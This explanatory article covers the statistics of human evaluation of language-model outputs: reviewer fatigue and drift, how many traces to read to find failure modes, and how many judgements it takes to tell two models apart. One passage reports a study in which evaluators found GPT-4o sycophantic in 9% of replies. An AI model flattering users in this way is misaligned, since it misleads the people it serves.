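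Other studies can't measure fatigue because everyone saw the same items in the same order. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) had people review software fixes for four security flaws, which took about 68 minutes on average. The same flaw always came last, so any change in the answers could be due to fatigue, practice or the flaw itself.

A better experiment would use one set of outputs, with known errors planted in some of them, and randomly assign reviewers to sessions of, say, half an hour, two hours or four hours. Each reviewer would see the outputs in a different order. Researchers could then compare how many errors reviewers caught and how many good outputs they wrongly rejected at each point in the session.

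### Planning a session

Presenting items in random order has the best support. To compare two models, it is safest to show both answers to the same reviewer together, with the pairs in random order and each model on the left half the time. If reviewers must score answers separately, the team should mix the models within every session. Thomas and colleagues also recommend releasing all systems' outputs for rating at the same time and including some overlap between batches. When a team tests a new model months after the old one, it should ask reviewers to judge some of the old outputs again, because the original scores may reflect different people, hours or habits.

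Breaks are sensible for reviewers' comfort, but there is little evidence on how long or frequent they should be. The annotators who explained memes took compulsory breaks, and *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) imposed one halfway through its sessions. Neither study tested whether the breaks improved judgement. Letting reviewers stop when they feel their attention slipping fits the screening evidence better than interrupting them on a schedule. After a long break, judging a few practice outputs can help them return to the agreed standard.

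Caps on the number of outputs have equally little direct support. Thomas and colleagues say that a cap may be worthwhile, but didn't test one. Aledhari and colleagues set a limit as a precaution, as did Sakib and colleagues, and there is no reason to think either limit would suit another task. A cap matters more when the aim is to estimate a failure rate, because the estimate is directly biased if reviewers grow more lenient. In a randomised comparison, a longer session does serious harm only if reviewers become less able to tell better outputs from worse ones.

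Teams can check for drift by showing a reviewer some of the same outputs again later in the session, without telling them. People are somewhat inconsistent even without drift, so the check needs many repeats. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), people scoring translations on a 100-point scale differed from their own earlier scores by an average of 5.9 points in one set of results. If those differences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 7.4 points. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a study of speech translation, included 30 repeats in each survey of 630 ratings. With 30 repeats and the same inconsistency, one person's scores would have to drift by about 2.7 points before the change could be clearly distinguished from chance. Bing's hourly drift is less than half as large, so detecting it would require pooling repeats from several reviewers.

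Repeating items during a session shows whether a reviewer's standard has changed, but it doesn't reveal errors the reviewer misses both times. Planted errors can show whether the reviewer has become worse at telling good outputs from bad ones, but they have to be realistic, because very easy checks mainly identify people who were never trying. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* used attention checks with known answers and kept only 264 of 407 submissions. People who failed typically spent 4.5 seconds per question, compared with 8.6 for those who passed. A tired but conscientious reviewer would probably pass such checks.

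Realistic checks take up a lot of reviewing time. Suppose a reviewer judges one output a minute and the team plants 20 errors in the first hour and 20 in the fourth. If the reviewer catches 16 in the first hour and 12 in the fourth, the difference could easily be luck. The same fall from 80% to 60% across ten reviewers, each given the same number of checks, would be convincing evidence of a decline, but a third of the outputs they judged in those two hours would be checks.

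## How many outputs must be read to find how a model fails?

Planted errors can only test whether a reviewer catches failures the team already knows about. To find the others, someone has to read ordinary outputs. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught their method to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommend reading at least 100 traces. We can estimate with simple arithmetic what a reviewer can expect to find in 100 traces and what they will probably miss.

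### From notes to failure modes

*Building eval systems that improve your AI product* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) illustrates the procedure with an assistant for people renting apartments. One person who knows the business (or several, in a large organisation) reads about 100 interactions, picked at random to begin with. The reviewer marks each one pass or fail and writes a note explaining why, which should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand. In one conversation, for example, the assistant offered a virtual tour that the company didn't provide.

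Reviewers also note problems that aren't the model's fault. In an example from hamel.dev, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but has no way to fetch the tracking link. Reviewers leave the causes for later so that they can get through more traces.

After reading a few dozen traces, the reviewer sorts similar notes into groups. For the apartment assistant, the main groups were awkward conversation or lost context, failure to pass the customer to a human, and trouble with rescheduling appointments. Husain and Shankar suggest fewer than ten main failure modes. A language model can propose the groups, but the reviewer has to check them. The reviewer then counts the cases in each group to see what to fix first, and keeps reading until saturation, when new traces reveal no new kinds of failure.

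A team has to repeat this review as its product changes. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends reviewing at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, with 10 to 20 a week in between, mostly unusual ones. *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) suggests spending half an hour reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after any significant change, such as a new prompt.

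Half an hour for 20 to 50 outputs allows 36 to 90 seconds each, which is enough to read about 140 to 360 words at an average speed, with no time left for notes. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025), a set of notes on Husain and Shankar's course, gives about an hour for 100 traces, which is also 36 seconds each. These times are realistic for short chats, but reading 100 traces that average 1,000 words takes seven hours.

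### Where the hundred comes from

According to Strick van Linschoten, Husain told the class that 100 was "just a magic number to get you started". In *Standout Ideas from Lesson 2 of the AI Evals Course* (2025), another student takes the number as a warning that 10 or 15 traces aren't enough. skills.sh's *Error Analysis* (2026), a set of instructions for AI coding agents from the same course, makes the stronger claim that new kinds of failure stop appearing at roughly 100 traces, depending on how complex the system is.

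In July 2025, Husain and Shankar's *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* advised people to read at least 100 traces. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026), an AI agent helps to assemble a pool of 100 varied traces. The reviewer annotates at least 30 of them alone, because early suggestions from the agent could bias the reviewer's judgement. The agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that also updates the list of failure modes as the reviewer works and chooses which traces to show next.

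It isn't clear whether the reviewer should still read all 100. The 2026 guide recommends reviewing at least that many, but Husain and Shankar's revised guide to error analysis treats 100 as the size of the pool and says reviewers no longer have to go through all of it in order.

### The chance of meeting a failure

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of all outputs, and the reviewer picks outputs at random. Each output has a chance of 1 − p of being free of the failure, so the chance that *n* outputs are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the failure at least once is therefore

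1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure that affects 5% of outputs, 20 outputs give a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Outputs read | 10% failure | 5% failure | 2% failure | 1% failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 33% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 45% | 26% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99% | 99% | 87% | 63% |
| 300 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a reviewer needs to read ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) outputs, where p is the fraction of outputs with that failure. This comes to 59 outputs if the failure affects 5% of them, 299 if it affects 1%, and 2,995 if it affects 0.1%. At one minute per output, the reading takes about one hour, five hours and fifty hours, respectively.

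One hundred traces are therefore plenty for finding common failures. They also suit the next step in the procedure, in which the reviewer groups similar notes and so needs to see a failure at least twice. To have a 95% chance of that, the reviewer must read 93 outputs if the failure occurs in 5% of them, and 473 if it occurs in 1%. One hundred is a good number for failures with a frequency of about 5%, though Husain may have chosen it arbitrarily.

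A reviewer who reads 100 outputs and finds no failures can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. If a failure affected 2.95% of outputs, a reviewer would still see none in 100 about one time in twenty. For a shop whose assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, a 3% limit would allow up to 300 failures daily.

The half-hour check after a change can catch serious damage but not much else. A reviewer who reads 50 outputs will probably see a new failure that affects one conversation in twenty, but a reviewer who reads 20 has a 36% chance of missing it. Small samples can also make a failure seem more common than it is. In a 2024 paper on how people set standards for outputs, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues cite earlier research in which people new to writing prompts abandoned potentially good ones after a single failure. One failure in ten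 outputs is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

All these figures assume that each output has an independent chance of showing the failure. Suppose a team writes ten prompts and reads ten replies to each. If one prompt in twenty triggers the failure, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten prompts does, however many replies the team reads.

The same arithmetic applies to the agent in the 2026 procedure. If the 30 traces that the reviewer annotates alone are random, a failure that occurs in 1% of traces has only about a one in four chance of appearing among them. If it doesn't appear, the agent has no example to match. The agent may still find it by looking for traces unlike those already labelled, but how often this works is unknown.

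### When nothing new turns up

Reviewers don't know in advance how common the undiscovered failures are, so they need a rule for stopping. An undated earlier version of Husain's guide suggests reading at least 100 traces, then stopping if about 20 don't reveal a new category. Neither the July 2025 collection nor the September 2026 guide includes the 20-trace rule.

Reading 20 traces would not be enough on its own, because a failure that affects 5% of outputs has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of them. The minimum of 100 makes the rule safe for common failures, since the same failure has less than a 1% chance of being absent from all 100.

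A reviewer is more likely to stop too early when failures are rarer, especially if there are many of them. Suppose an assistant has ten failure modes, each affecting 1% of conversations independently of the others. After 100 random traces, the reviewer will have seen about six of them. There is a 43% chance that the last 20 of those traces revealed nothing new. In that case, the reviewer will mistake chance for saturation and stop with about four of the ten still undiscovered.

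A better way to judge how much is left is to count the failure modes that have appeared in only one trace. Suppose 100 random traces have revealed nine failure modes, and four of these appeared only once, each in a different trace. Any of those four traces would have revealed a new failure mode if it had come last. Since the traces are in random order, all 100 were equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last trace would reveal a new failure mode was about 4 in 100. The chance for the next trace is about the same. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

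An estimate based on four cases is rough, but reviewers can use it to predict how many more traces they must read to find a new failure mode, which they can't do just from a run of traces without one. At a 4% chance per trace, it will take about 25 more, and the team can decide whether that is worth the time.

Husain defends stopping early because the aim is to fix the most frequent failures, not to catch every possible one. That makes sense when the failures do similar amounts of harm, but less sense if a rare failure shows a customer someone else's address. A team can't judge when it is safe to stop from frequency alone, and the procedure's final counts rank failures by how often they occur, not by how much harm they do.

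A team that reads 100 new random traces every four weeks will have read 300 after twelve weeks, which gives it a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 1% of traces. This holds only if the failure was present throughout and the product didn't change much.

Saturation also applies only to the kind of traces the reviewer has been reading. A shop that has stopped finding new failures in questions about late parcels may find several more in its first week of selling overseas.

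### Failures that reviewers overlook

So far, the calculations have assumed that a reviewer who meets a failure always notices it. If the reviewer notices only a share *c* of the failures, the chance of finding one becomes

1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ

A 1% failure that the reviewer overlooks 30% of the time is as hard to find as a 0.7% failure that the reviewer always notices. For a 95% chance of finding it, the reviewer has to read 427 outputs instead of 299, or 498 if they overlook it 40% of the time. With 30% of failures overlooked, the chance of finding a 1% failure in the usual 100 traces falls from 63% to about 50%, and 100 traces that all appear clean are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 4.2% instead of 3%.

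Miss rates this high are common when people search pictures for something rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people miss a target much more often when it rarely appears. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of the pictures or fewer.

Making people search more carefully has proved difficult. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to remove the effect, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Results for having two people search are mixed.

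Showing people more targets did help. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, with a T in one display out of ten. In some sessions, they added 50 displays with feedback, all or half of which contained a T. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and their false alarms did not rise significantly. A later experiment suggested that the improvement came from believing targets were more common, rather than from the feedback.

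This remedy is less suited to finding unknown failures. When the students had to look for both T and O, the extra displays helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. If the same is true of text, planting false refund promises among a shop's outputs would make a reviewer better at spotting such promises but might not help much with other failures.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to reading. The students took about three seconds to decide that a display had no T, and they knew exactly what a T looked like. A reviewer spends much longer reading sentences and may notice a mistake without having looked for it. On the other hand, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to drifting attention, and a reviewer's attention could plausibly drift after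 forty good answers in a row. A miss rate of 30% is a reasonable number to plan with, but it was not measured in people who review language models.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer misses mistakes at random. A reviewer who doesn't know the shop's refund rule will overlook every mistake about it, so *c* is zero and no number of outputs is enough to reveal them.

### Criteria drift

Reading can also change what the reviewer counts as a failure. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They gave nine people who work with language models a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs good or bad, and then picks automated checks that agree with the user's marks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them work out their criteria. Even participants who had graded some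 outputs before setting any criteria kept refining their criteria afterward, and sometimes changed earlier grades.

Nine people trying one tool can't show how often this happens or how much it alters the results, but an example from hamel.dev shows how it can happen. A support agent passes every refund request to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer who starts from the policy will approve, and might realise how frustrating these conversations are for the customer only after reading several.

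Suppose a reviewer's standard changes at trace 60. The reviewer judged the first 59 traces by the old standard and must reread them to get an accurate count. If one trace in ten has the problem, a reviewer who doesn't go back will record about four cases in 100 traces instead of ten, and may rank the problem too low. A review of 100 traces can therefore involve well over 100 readings. Husain's 2026 tool automates some of this work by searching earlier traces whenever the reviewer describes a new failure mode.

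A change in criteria can also undo saturation. Twenty traces with nothing new are evidence only that the reviewer has run out of failures to find under the current criteria. After the change, the reviewer may find failures in traces that had already passed.

Strick van Linschoten reports that the course advised reviewers to welcome criteria drift as a sign that they understand their data better. This advice is good as long as reviewers can write down what changed and why, since standards can also slip when reviewers are tired.

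### Random and targeted samples

Reading at random is a slow way to study a rare failure. If a failure occurs in 1% of traces, collecting 50 examples means reading about 5,000 random traces, which takes about 83 hours at a minute each. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) therefore suggest starting with broad exploration and relying more on targeted methods as the team learns where to look.

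Each of the targeted methods for choosing what to read has a weakness. A team can read the conversations that customers complained about, but a customer may believe the assistant when it wrongly refuses a refund, and never complain. The team can read the slowest runs or those with the most tool calls, but these may have nothing wrong with them. It can use software to flag likely failures, but this favours the kinds of failure the software can already detect. Grouping traces by content and reading some from every group is less narrow, but the result depends on how the team forms the groups.

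When the team has a good clue about where a failure occurs, reviewers can find it with much less reading. Suppose the shop's assistant falsely promises refunds in 1% of all conversations. The payment system returns an error in 4% of conversations, and the assistant makes a false promise in a fifth of those. A reviewer who reads only conversations with payment errors needs to read 14 for a 95% chance of finding at least one false promise, instead of the 299 needed when sampling randomly from all conversations.

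The same reviewer would learn very little about false promises in conversations without payment errors. False promises caused by payment errors occur in 0.8% of all conversations, and those with other causes occur in another 0.2%. The reviewer would need to read more than 1,400 random traces without payment errors to have a 95% chance of finding a false promise. This is why Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random traces in every batch.

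The targeted sample has a failure rate of 20%, but the true rate for all conversations is 1%, so the reviewer has to weight the sample's rate by the share of conversations it represents. Conversations with payment errors are 4% of the total, so they contribute 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate. The reviewer still needs a rate for the other 96%. If 100 random traces from that group contain no false promises, the rate there could still be almost 3%. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.8% to about 3.6%, even if the 20% is exact.

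The team can use weighting here because it knows how large each group is. Weighting is much harder when an agent picks each trace in response to the reviewer's last label, because nobody knows how likely each trace was to be picked. Even a pool chosen only for variety can give the wrong failure rate. If an agent takes ten traces from each of ten groups, and one group is overseas orders, those orders will make up 10% of the pool even if they are only 1% of the shop's business. An assistant that fails on every overseas order and no others would then seem to fail ten times as often as it does.

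A team with no users yet can invent conversations by writing prompts that combine features such as the type of problem, the customer's mood and whether they have written before. The team then runs these prompts through the system and reads the traces. This can reveal failures before any customer encounters them, but it can't show how common they will be either (hamel.dev).

A random sample for estimating a failure's rate should also exclude the traces that suggested the failure's definition, since the reviewer may have noticed the failure only because it happened to be unusually common in them. Even a fresh sample of 100 traces gives only a rough estimate. If five of them contain the failure, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

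## How many judgements does it take to tell two models apart?

Reading 100 outputs will reveal most of a model's common failures, but comparing two models on 100 prompts often won't show which is better. Suppose careful reviewers would prefer the shop's new model to its old one in 60% of decisive judgements. After 100 such judgements, the team has only about an even chance of ruling out luck.

The preference margin, δ, is how far a model's share of wins would be from an even split if the reviewing went on forever. Its share in one study may differ. Here δ is 0.10. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. A study that always announced a winner would detect every difference, so researchers also limit false alarms, usually by accepting a 5% chance of declaring a winner when the two models are equally good.

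### The sample-size formula

If reviewers make n independent, decisive judgements, the share that a model wins will differ from its long-run value by chance. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is about 1/(2√n) when each model wins about half the time.

At the 5% level, researchers declare a winner only if the share is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. A model whose true margin sits exactly on that threshold will fall short of it half the time. To clear it nine times in ten, the true margin has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger:

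δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n)

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) recommends this standard formula for planning comparisons of AI models. For δ = 0.10, it gives 263 judgements. The team can then declare a model better only if it wins at least 148 of them. A model with a true share of 60% will win about 158 on average and reach 148 about 90% of the time.

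| Share won | Margin δ | Decisive judgements needed | Hours at 1 minute each | Hours at 5.2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 117 | 2 | 10 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 4.4 | 23 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 | 12 | 63 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 | 18 | 91 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 | 110 | 570 |

The last column uses the median time student readers took to compare two short stories. The formula gives 117 observations for detecting a 65% win rate, close to the independent calculation of about 114 in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own medical answers.

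Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed, so if reviewers guess on half of the pairs, the team needs 1,052 judgements instead of 263. Lowering the power from 90% to 80% makes a smaller difference, because the team still needs 197 judgements to detect a margin of 0.10.

More accurate reviewers reduce the number of judgements needed to tell two similar systems apart, but the number remains large. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, imagined a reviewer who always gives a translation its correct score from 0 to 100. Detecting a one-point difference between two systems would still take at least 10,000 judgements, because translation quality varies from sentence to sentence and the average depends on which sentences are sampled. Real reviewers in their data needed about twice as many judgements as the perfect reviewer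 to be equally accurate.

### Why fifty once seemed enough

In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) concluded that people could pick the better of two models from about 50 summaries. They hired freelancers to rank summaries of 100 news articles from each of three sources, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from the 100 and found that the winner never changed with sets of 50.

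StableLM, an early open model, won only 21% of its overall comparisons with GPT-4. That is 29 percentage points below an even split, a gap that takes 32 judgements to detect. StableLM beat FlanT5, another older model, by 54% to 46%, and confirming a lead that small would take more than 1,600 judgements. Drawing 50 articles from the same 100 also can't show whether a new set of 100 would favour the same model.

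The winner depended on what the freelancers were judging. When they had to say which summary best captured the main details, StableLM's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21% to 76%. A team therefore can't assume that a margin between two models on one question will hold on another.

Small samples are still the norm. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 recent conference papers that used people to evaluate long generated texts. The median sample was 170 items, the most common number of annotators was three, and none of the papers used a power calculation to choose the sample size. If each item were one decisive comparison, 170 items would be enough to detect a 62% win rate with 90% power, but not one much closer to 50%.

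### How close are real models?

Lee applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. Thirty-four pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes. Most of these pairs were easy to tell apart. The median margin was 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect, but six pairs had margins of 0.10 or less.

According to the paper, these close pairs need 500 judgements or more. That figure describes a typical pair in the group. The median margin among the six was 0.072, which takes 506 judgements. Pairs with smaller margins need more, while a pair with a margin of exactly 0.10 needs only the 263 that the formula gives.

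Six close pairs out of 34 are too few to estimate how common close contests are. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 35%. The sample was not random, since Lee points out that pairs with a clear difference tend to get more votes. The main vote collections also date from 2023, when the available models differed widely. A team choosing between two of today's leading models, or two versions of its own, probably faces a closer contest.

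Lee found close pairs in other data too. In MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks and explicit criteria, three of the 15 pairs were close, with a median margin of 0.037. In Pick-a-Pic, where people choose between two generated images, 14.2% of comparisons had margins of 0.10 or less. In BigCodeArena, where people choose between two models' programs and can run them first, 41% did.

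The image and code percentages are rough because Lee included any comparison with at least ten decisive judgements. A model that would win 70% in the long run has about a one in three chance of winning four, five or six out of ten, which would make the contest look close. Each image comparison also covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show how close two image models are overall.

Close pairs also produce more ties. The median tie rate was 11% across all 34 Arena pairs but 21% among the close ones. At that rate, a team needs about 333 comparisons to get 263 decisive judgements.

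### Choosing the prompts

Choosing particular types of prompt doesn't save judgements if the new model wins equally often on every type. Suppose the shop's prompts fall into ten equally common types, such as late parcels and lost passwords, and the new model wins 56% of the time on each. The team needs 731 judgements whichever types it chooses, because a judgement about passwords is as informative as one about parcels.

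Lee calls this a diffuse signal and finds it in most of the data. Neglecting some types of prompt is also risky when a team doesn't know where the models differ, because they may differ on those prompts. Lee proves that giving every type its natural share of the judgements is the best protection against this worst case, up to a constant factor.

Dividing the judgements by prompt type can help when the difference between the models is concentrated in a few types. Suppose the models are equal on nine of ten types, but the new one wins 80% of comparisons on the tenth. The margin over all prompts is only 0.03, which takes more than 2,900 judgements to detect. On the tenth type alone the margin is 0.30, so 30 judgements are enough. The team could make 30 judgements on each type to find the promising one, then 30 more to confirm it, or 330 in all. The confirming judgements have to be new, because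 the most lopsided early score may have been due to chance.

Lee tested this two-stage method by replaying real votes. On Arena, it did not improve power on average. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs. Both MT-Bench averages are too low to be much use, since the test declares a winner 5% of the time even when the models are equal.

Choosing individual prompts can save somewhat more judgements. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) picked texts on which automated scores or the systems' outputs varied most. With these texts, they needed only about 70% of the human annotations that random texts required to rank translation systems equally well. A similar saving would reduce 731 judgements to about 510. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues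 (2023) reduced ties by up to 54% when they concentrated on the fifth of prompts that seemed most likely to separate the models.

A team ranking many models can also stop collecting judgements on the weak ones. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, simulated translation contests and ranked the best systems more accurately by shifting judgements towards the current leaders. This doesn't help once only two models are left, because neither can be dropped.

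Curated benchmarks such as MT-Bench use a fixed set of prompts, ideally ones on which models differ consistently. For pairs of models tested both ways, Lee found about 1.5 times as much variation between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair of models, and disagreement between voters was therefore counted as variation between prompts. MT-Bench had several votes per prompt, so Lee could separate the two. Adding them back together for MT-Bench reduces the ratio to about 1.3.

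The benefit of curation is also hard to see in the margins. The median margin was 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Arena, although these figures cover different sets of models. Lee reports that, with equal numbers of judgements, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench, so curation may help, but the evidence is mixed.

Curated prompts can show a larger difference between two models than customers' questions would. A model might win 65% of comparisons on hard reasoning problems but only 51% on the questions that customers ask. It takes 117 judgements to establish the first result and more than 26,000 to establish the second, but the second matters more to the shop. Lee therefore warns against using margins from a curated benchmark to plan a study of ordinary use.

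### GPT-4o against GPT-5

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was stiff and robotic. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation and training data to AI developers, compared the two. Its 490 paid evaluators wrote prompts in which they asked for life advice, vented or raised other personal matters, and read a reply from each model without knowing which was which. They spent 750 hours on 850 conversations and preferred GPT-4o in 48% of them and GPT-5 in 43%, with the other 9% tied.

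Surge AI describes GPT-4o as "slightly preferred" in its results but calls this a "clear preference" in its conclusion. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won 52.7% of about 774 judgements. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time (p ≈ 0.13), so the result doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. Rounding in the published percentages doesn't explain this, because p would still be about 0.07 if the exact figures were 48.5% and 42.5%.

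A study of this size has at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two models only if the true margin is 0.058 or more. If the true margin is 0.027, the chance is about one in three. Raising it to 90% would take roughly 3,500 decisive judgements, or about 3,800 conversations including ties. At Surge AI's pace of 53 minutes per conversation, one person would need about 3,400 hours, or about 570 six-hour days.

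The company has a commercial interest in showing that human evaluation gives clear answers, but it paid for the study itself and published the numbers needed to check its conclusion.

Evaluators probably spent much of the 53 minutes on work that a simple preference doesn't require. They gave each reply 13 labels, for qualities such as tone and emotional intelligence, and wrote a reason for every label. Broukhim and colleagues' participants, who only had to read and score two replies, took 79 seconds per pair. At that pace, 3,800 comparisons would take about 84 hours.

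The labels showed a clear difference that the overall preference did not. Evaluators marked 9% of GPT-4o's replies as sycophantic, or too flattering, compared with 2% of GPT-5's. With 850 replies from each model, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the shop is mainly worried about flattery, it could find out which model flatters less with far fewer conversations than it would need to find an overall winner.

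### When judgements are not independent

Another blind comparison of the same two models favoured GPT-5 instead. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven students each compared 20 pairs of stories, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-5 set to reason at length. They preferred GPT-5's story in 62.9% of the 140 comparisons. This doesn't contradict Surge AI's result, since writing fiction is a different task from giving life advice.

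If the 140 choices were independent, the result would be strong evidence for GPT-5, with a p-value of about 0.002. But they came from only seven readers and 20 pairs of stories. After accounting for this, the paper gives a 95% interval of 45.7% to 80.8%, which includes an even split. About 30 independent judgements would give an interval that wide.

Repeated judgements by one person show less about readers in general than the same number from different people, because one person's tastes affect all of them. A reader who dislikes GPT-4o's style will keep choosing against it, and each further choice adds less information. Individual students chose the reasoning model from 37% to 80% of the time over the study's 60 pairs, which also included stories by two DeepSeek models. If only one of those students had judged the stories, the study could have reached either conclusion.

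Repeated judgements on one prompt have a similar problem. If 100 people compare the two replies about the late parcel and all prefer the correct one, the shop learns that this reply is better but very little about which model handles refunds better, because the other model may rarely make that mistake.

Statisticians describe the overlap by a correlation, ρ. For one reviewer's judgements, ρ is 0 if knowing one choice doesn't help to predict the next, and 1 if the reviewer always favours the same model. If each reviewer makes m of the n judgements, and every judgement is on a different prompt, they are worth about

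n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The story study's estimates of how much readers differed imply a ρ of roughly 0.1. With that value, the worth of 1,000 judgements depends heavily on how many people make them.

| Reviewers | Judgements each | Worth in independent judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 92 |
| 50 | 20 | 345 |
| 100 | 10 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Ten reviewers with this correlation can never provide more information than 100 independent judgements, however long they work. This limit applies when the team wants to know what users in general would prefer. It doesn't apply if the shop is choosing a drafting tool for its own ten support staff, because their tastes are what it wants to measure. The correlation should also be lower when reviewers are checking facts, because personal taste matters less. Surge AI's evaluators averaged fewer than two conversations each, so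 its 774 decisive judgements need little correction for this correlation.

Lee reports that correlation between votes made almost no difference in the Arena data. However, the test covered only votes on the same prompt, and more than 99.9% of prompts had just one vote for a given pair of models, so there were almost no votes to compare. The test also did not check whether the same visitors had voted many times.

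Other data suggest that the effect can be large. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons of two models using people's ratings of toxic comments. The comments came in batches of 20, and the same group of people rated every comment in a batch. When the simulation kept these batches together instead of treating each comment's raters as unrelated, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference rose from 500 to between 1,000 and 2,500, depending on how the researchers scored the models.

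### More reviewers or more prompts?

The uncertainty in a comparison has three parts. Its variance, the square of the standard error, is roughly

a / (number of prompts) + b / (number of reviewers) + c / (number of judgements)

Here *a* reflects how much the better model's advantage varies between prompts, *b* how much it varies between reviewers, and *c* the remaining randomness in each judgement. Extra judgements reduce only the contribution of *c* unless they also bring in new prompts or new reviewers.

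New prompts are usually easy to get, so it makes sense to collect only one judgement on each. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, using nearly 140,000 ratings of short translated passages. Three professional translators rated each passage. The researchers simulated many small studies and checked how often repeating a study gave the same ranking of translation systems. For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They also recommend giving all systems' translations of a document to the same reviewer and dividing the work equally among reviewers, so that no one reviewer's habits dominate.

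They caution that other tasks may differ, and the story comparison does. In 12 of the paper's 18 analyses, readers varied more than story pairs. We can use the typical amounts of variation it reports to estimate the standard error for other designs with the same 140 choices. With seven readers and 20 pairs, the standard error is about 7.6 percentage points. Using 140 different pairs would reduce it only to 7.1, while having 140 readers judge one pair each would reduce it to about 5.

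The best balance between items and ratings per item also depends on how researchers score the result. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more items worked better for counting which of two models came closer to people's ratings more often, while more ratings per item worked better for measuring the models' average distance from those ratings. For a simple count of preferences, it makes sense to start by adding prompts, but the team also needs a reasonable number of reviewers. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, stable rankings of five to seven systems took about 100 to 200 raters and about 1,000 sentences.

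Giving a few prompts to several people is still useful. If every prompt has only one reviewer, the team can't tell whether its reviewers agree or whether one has misunderstood the task. A small shared set lets the team check this and uses little of the budget.

### Setting the number in advance

Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements, then using the formula to plan the full study. A pilot of this size can reveal a very large difference between models, but it is too imprecise to measure a small one. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgements, so the estimated margin is 0.06 and the full study needs 731 judgements. But the model's true win rate could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At 70% the study would need only 66 judgements, and at 42% the other model is better.

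A safer approach is to decide what difference would matter. If the shop would switch only to a model that wins at least 60% of the time, it can plan for 263 decisive judgements, plus more to allow for ties and for reviewers who each judge many pairs. It doesn't need to spend weeks looking for a margin of 0.02 that wouldn't change its decision.

The team should also not stop as soon as one model appears to be winning. If it tests for a difference after every 50 judgements, up to 500, and stops at the first result that meets the 5% standard, it will declare a winner between two equal models about 19% of the time. Statisticians have stricter thresholds for repeated checks, and Wei and Jia suggest using such methods to save judgements when the difference turns out to be large.

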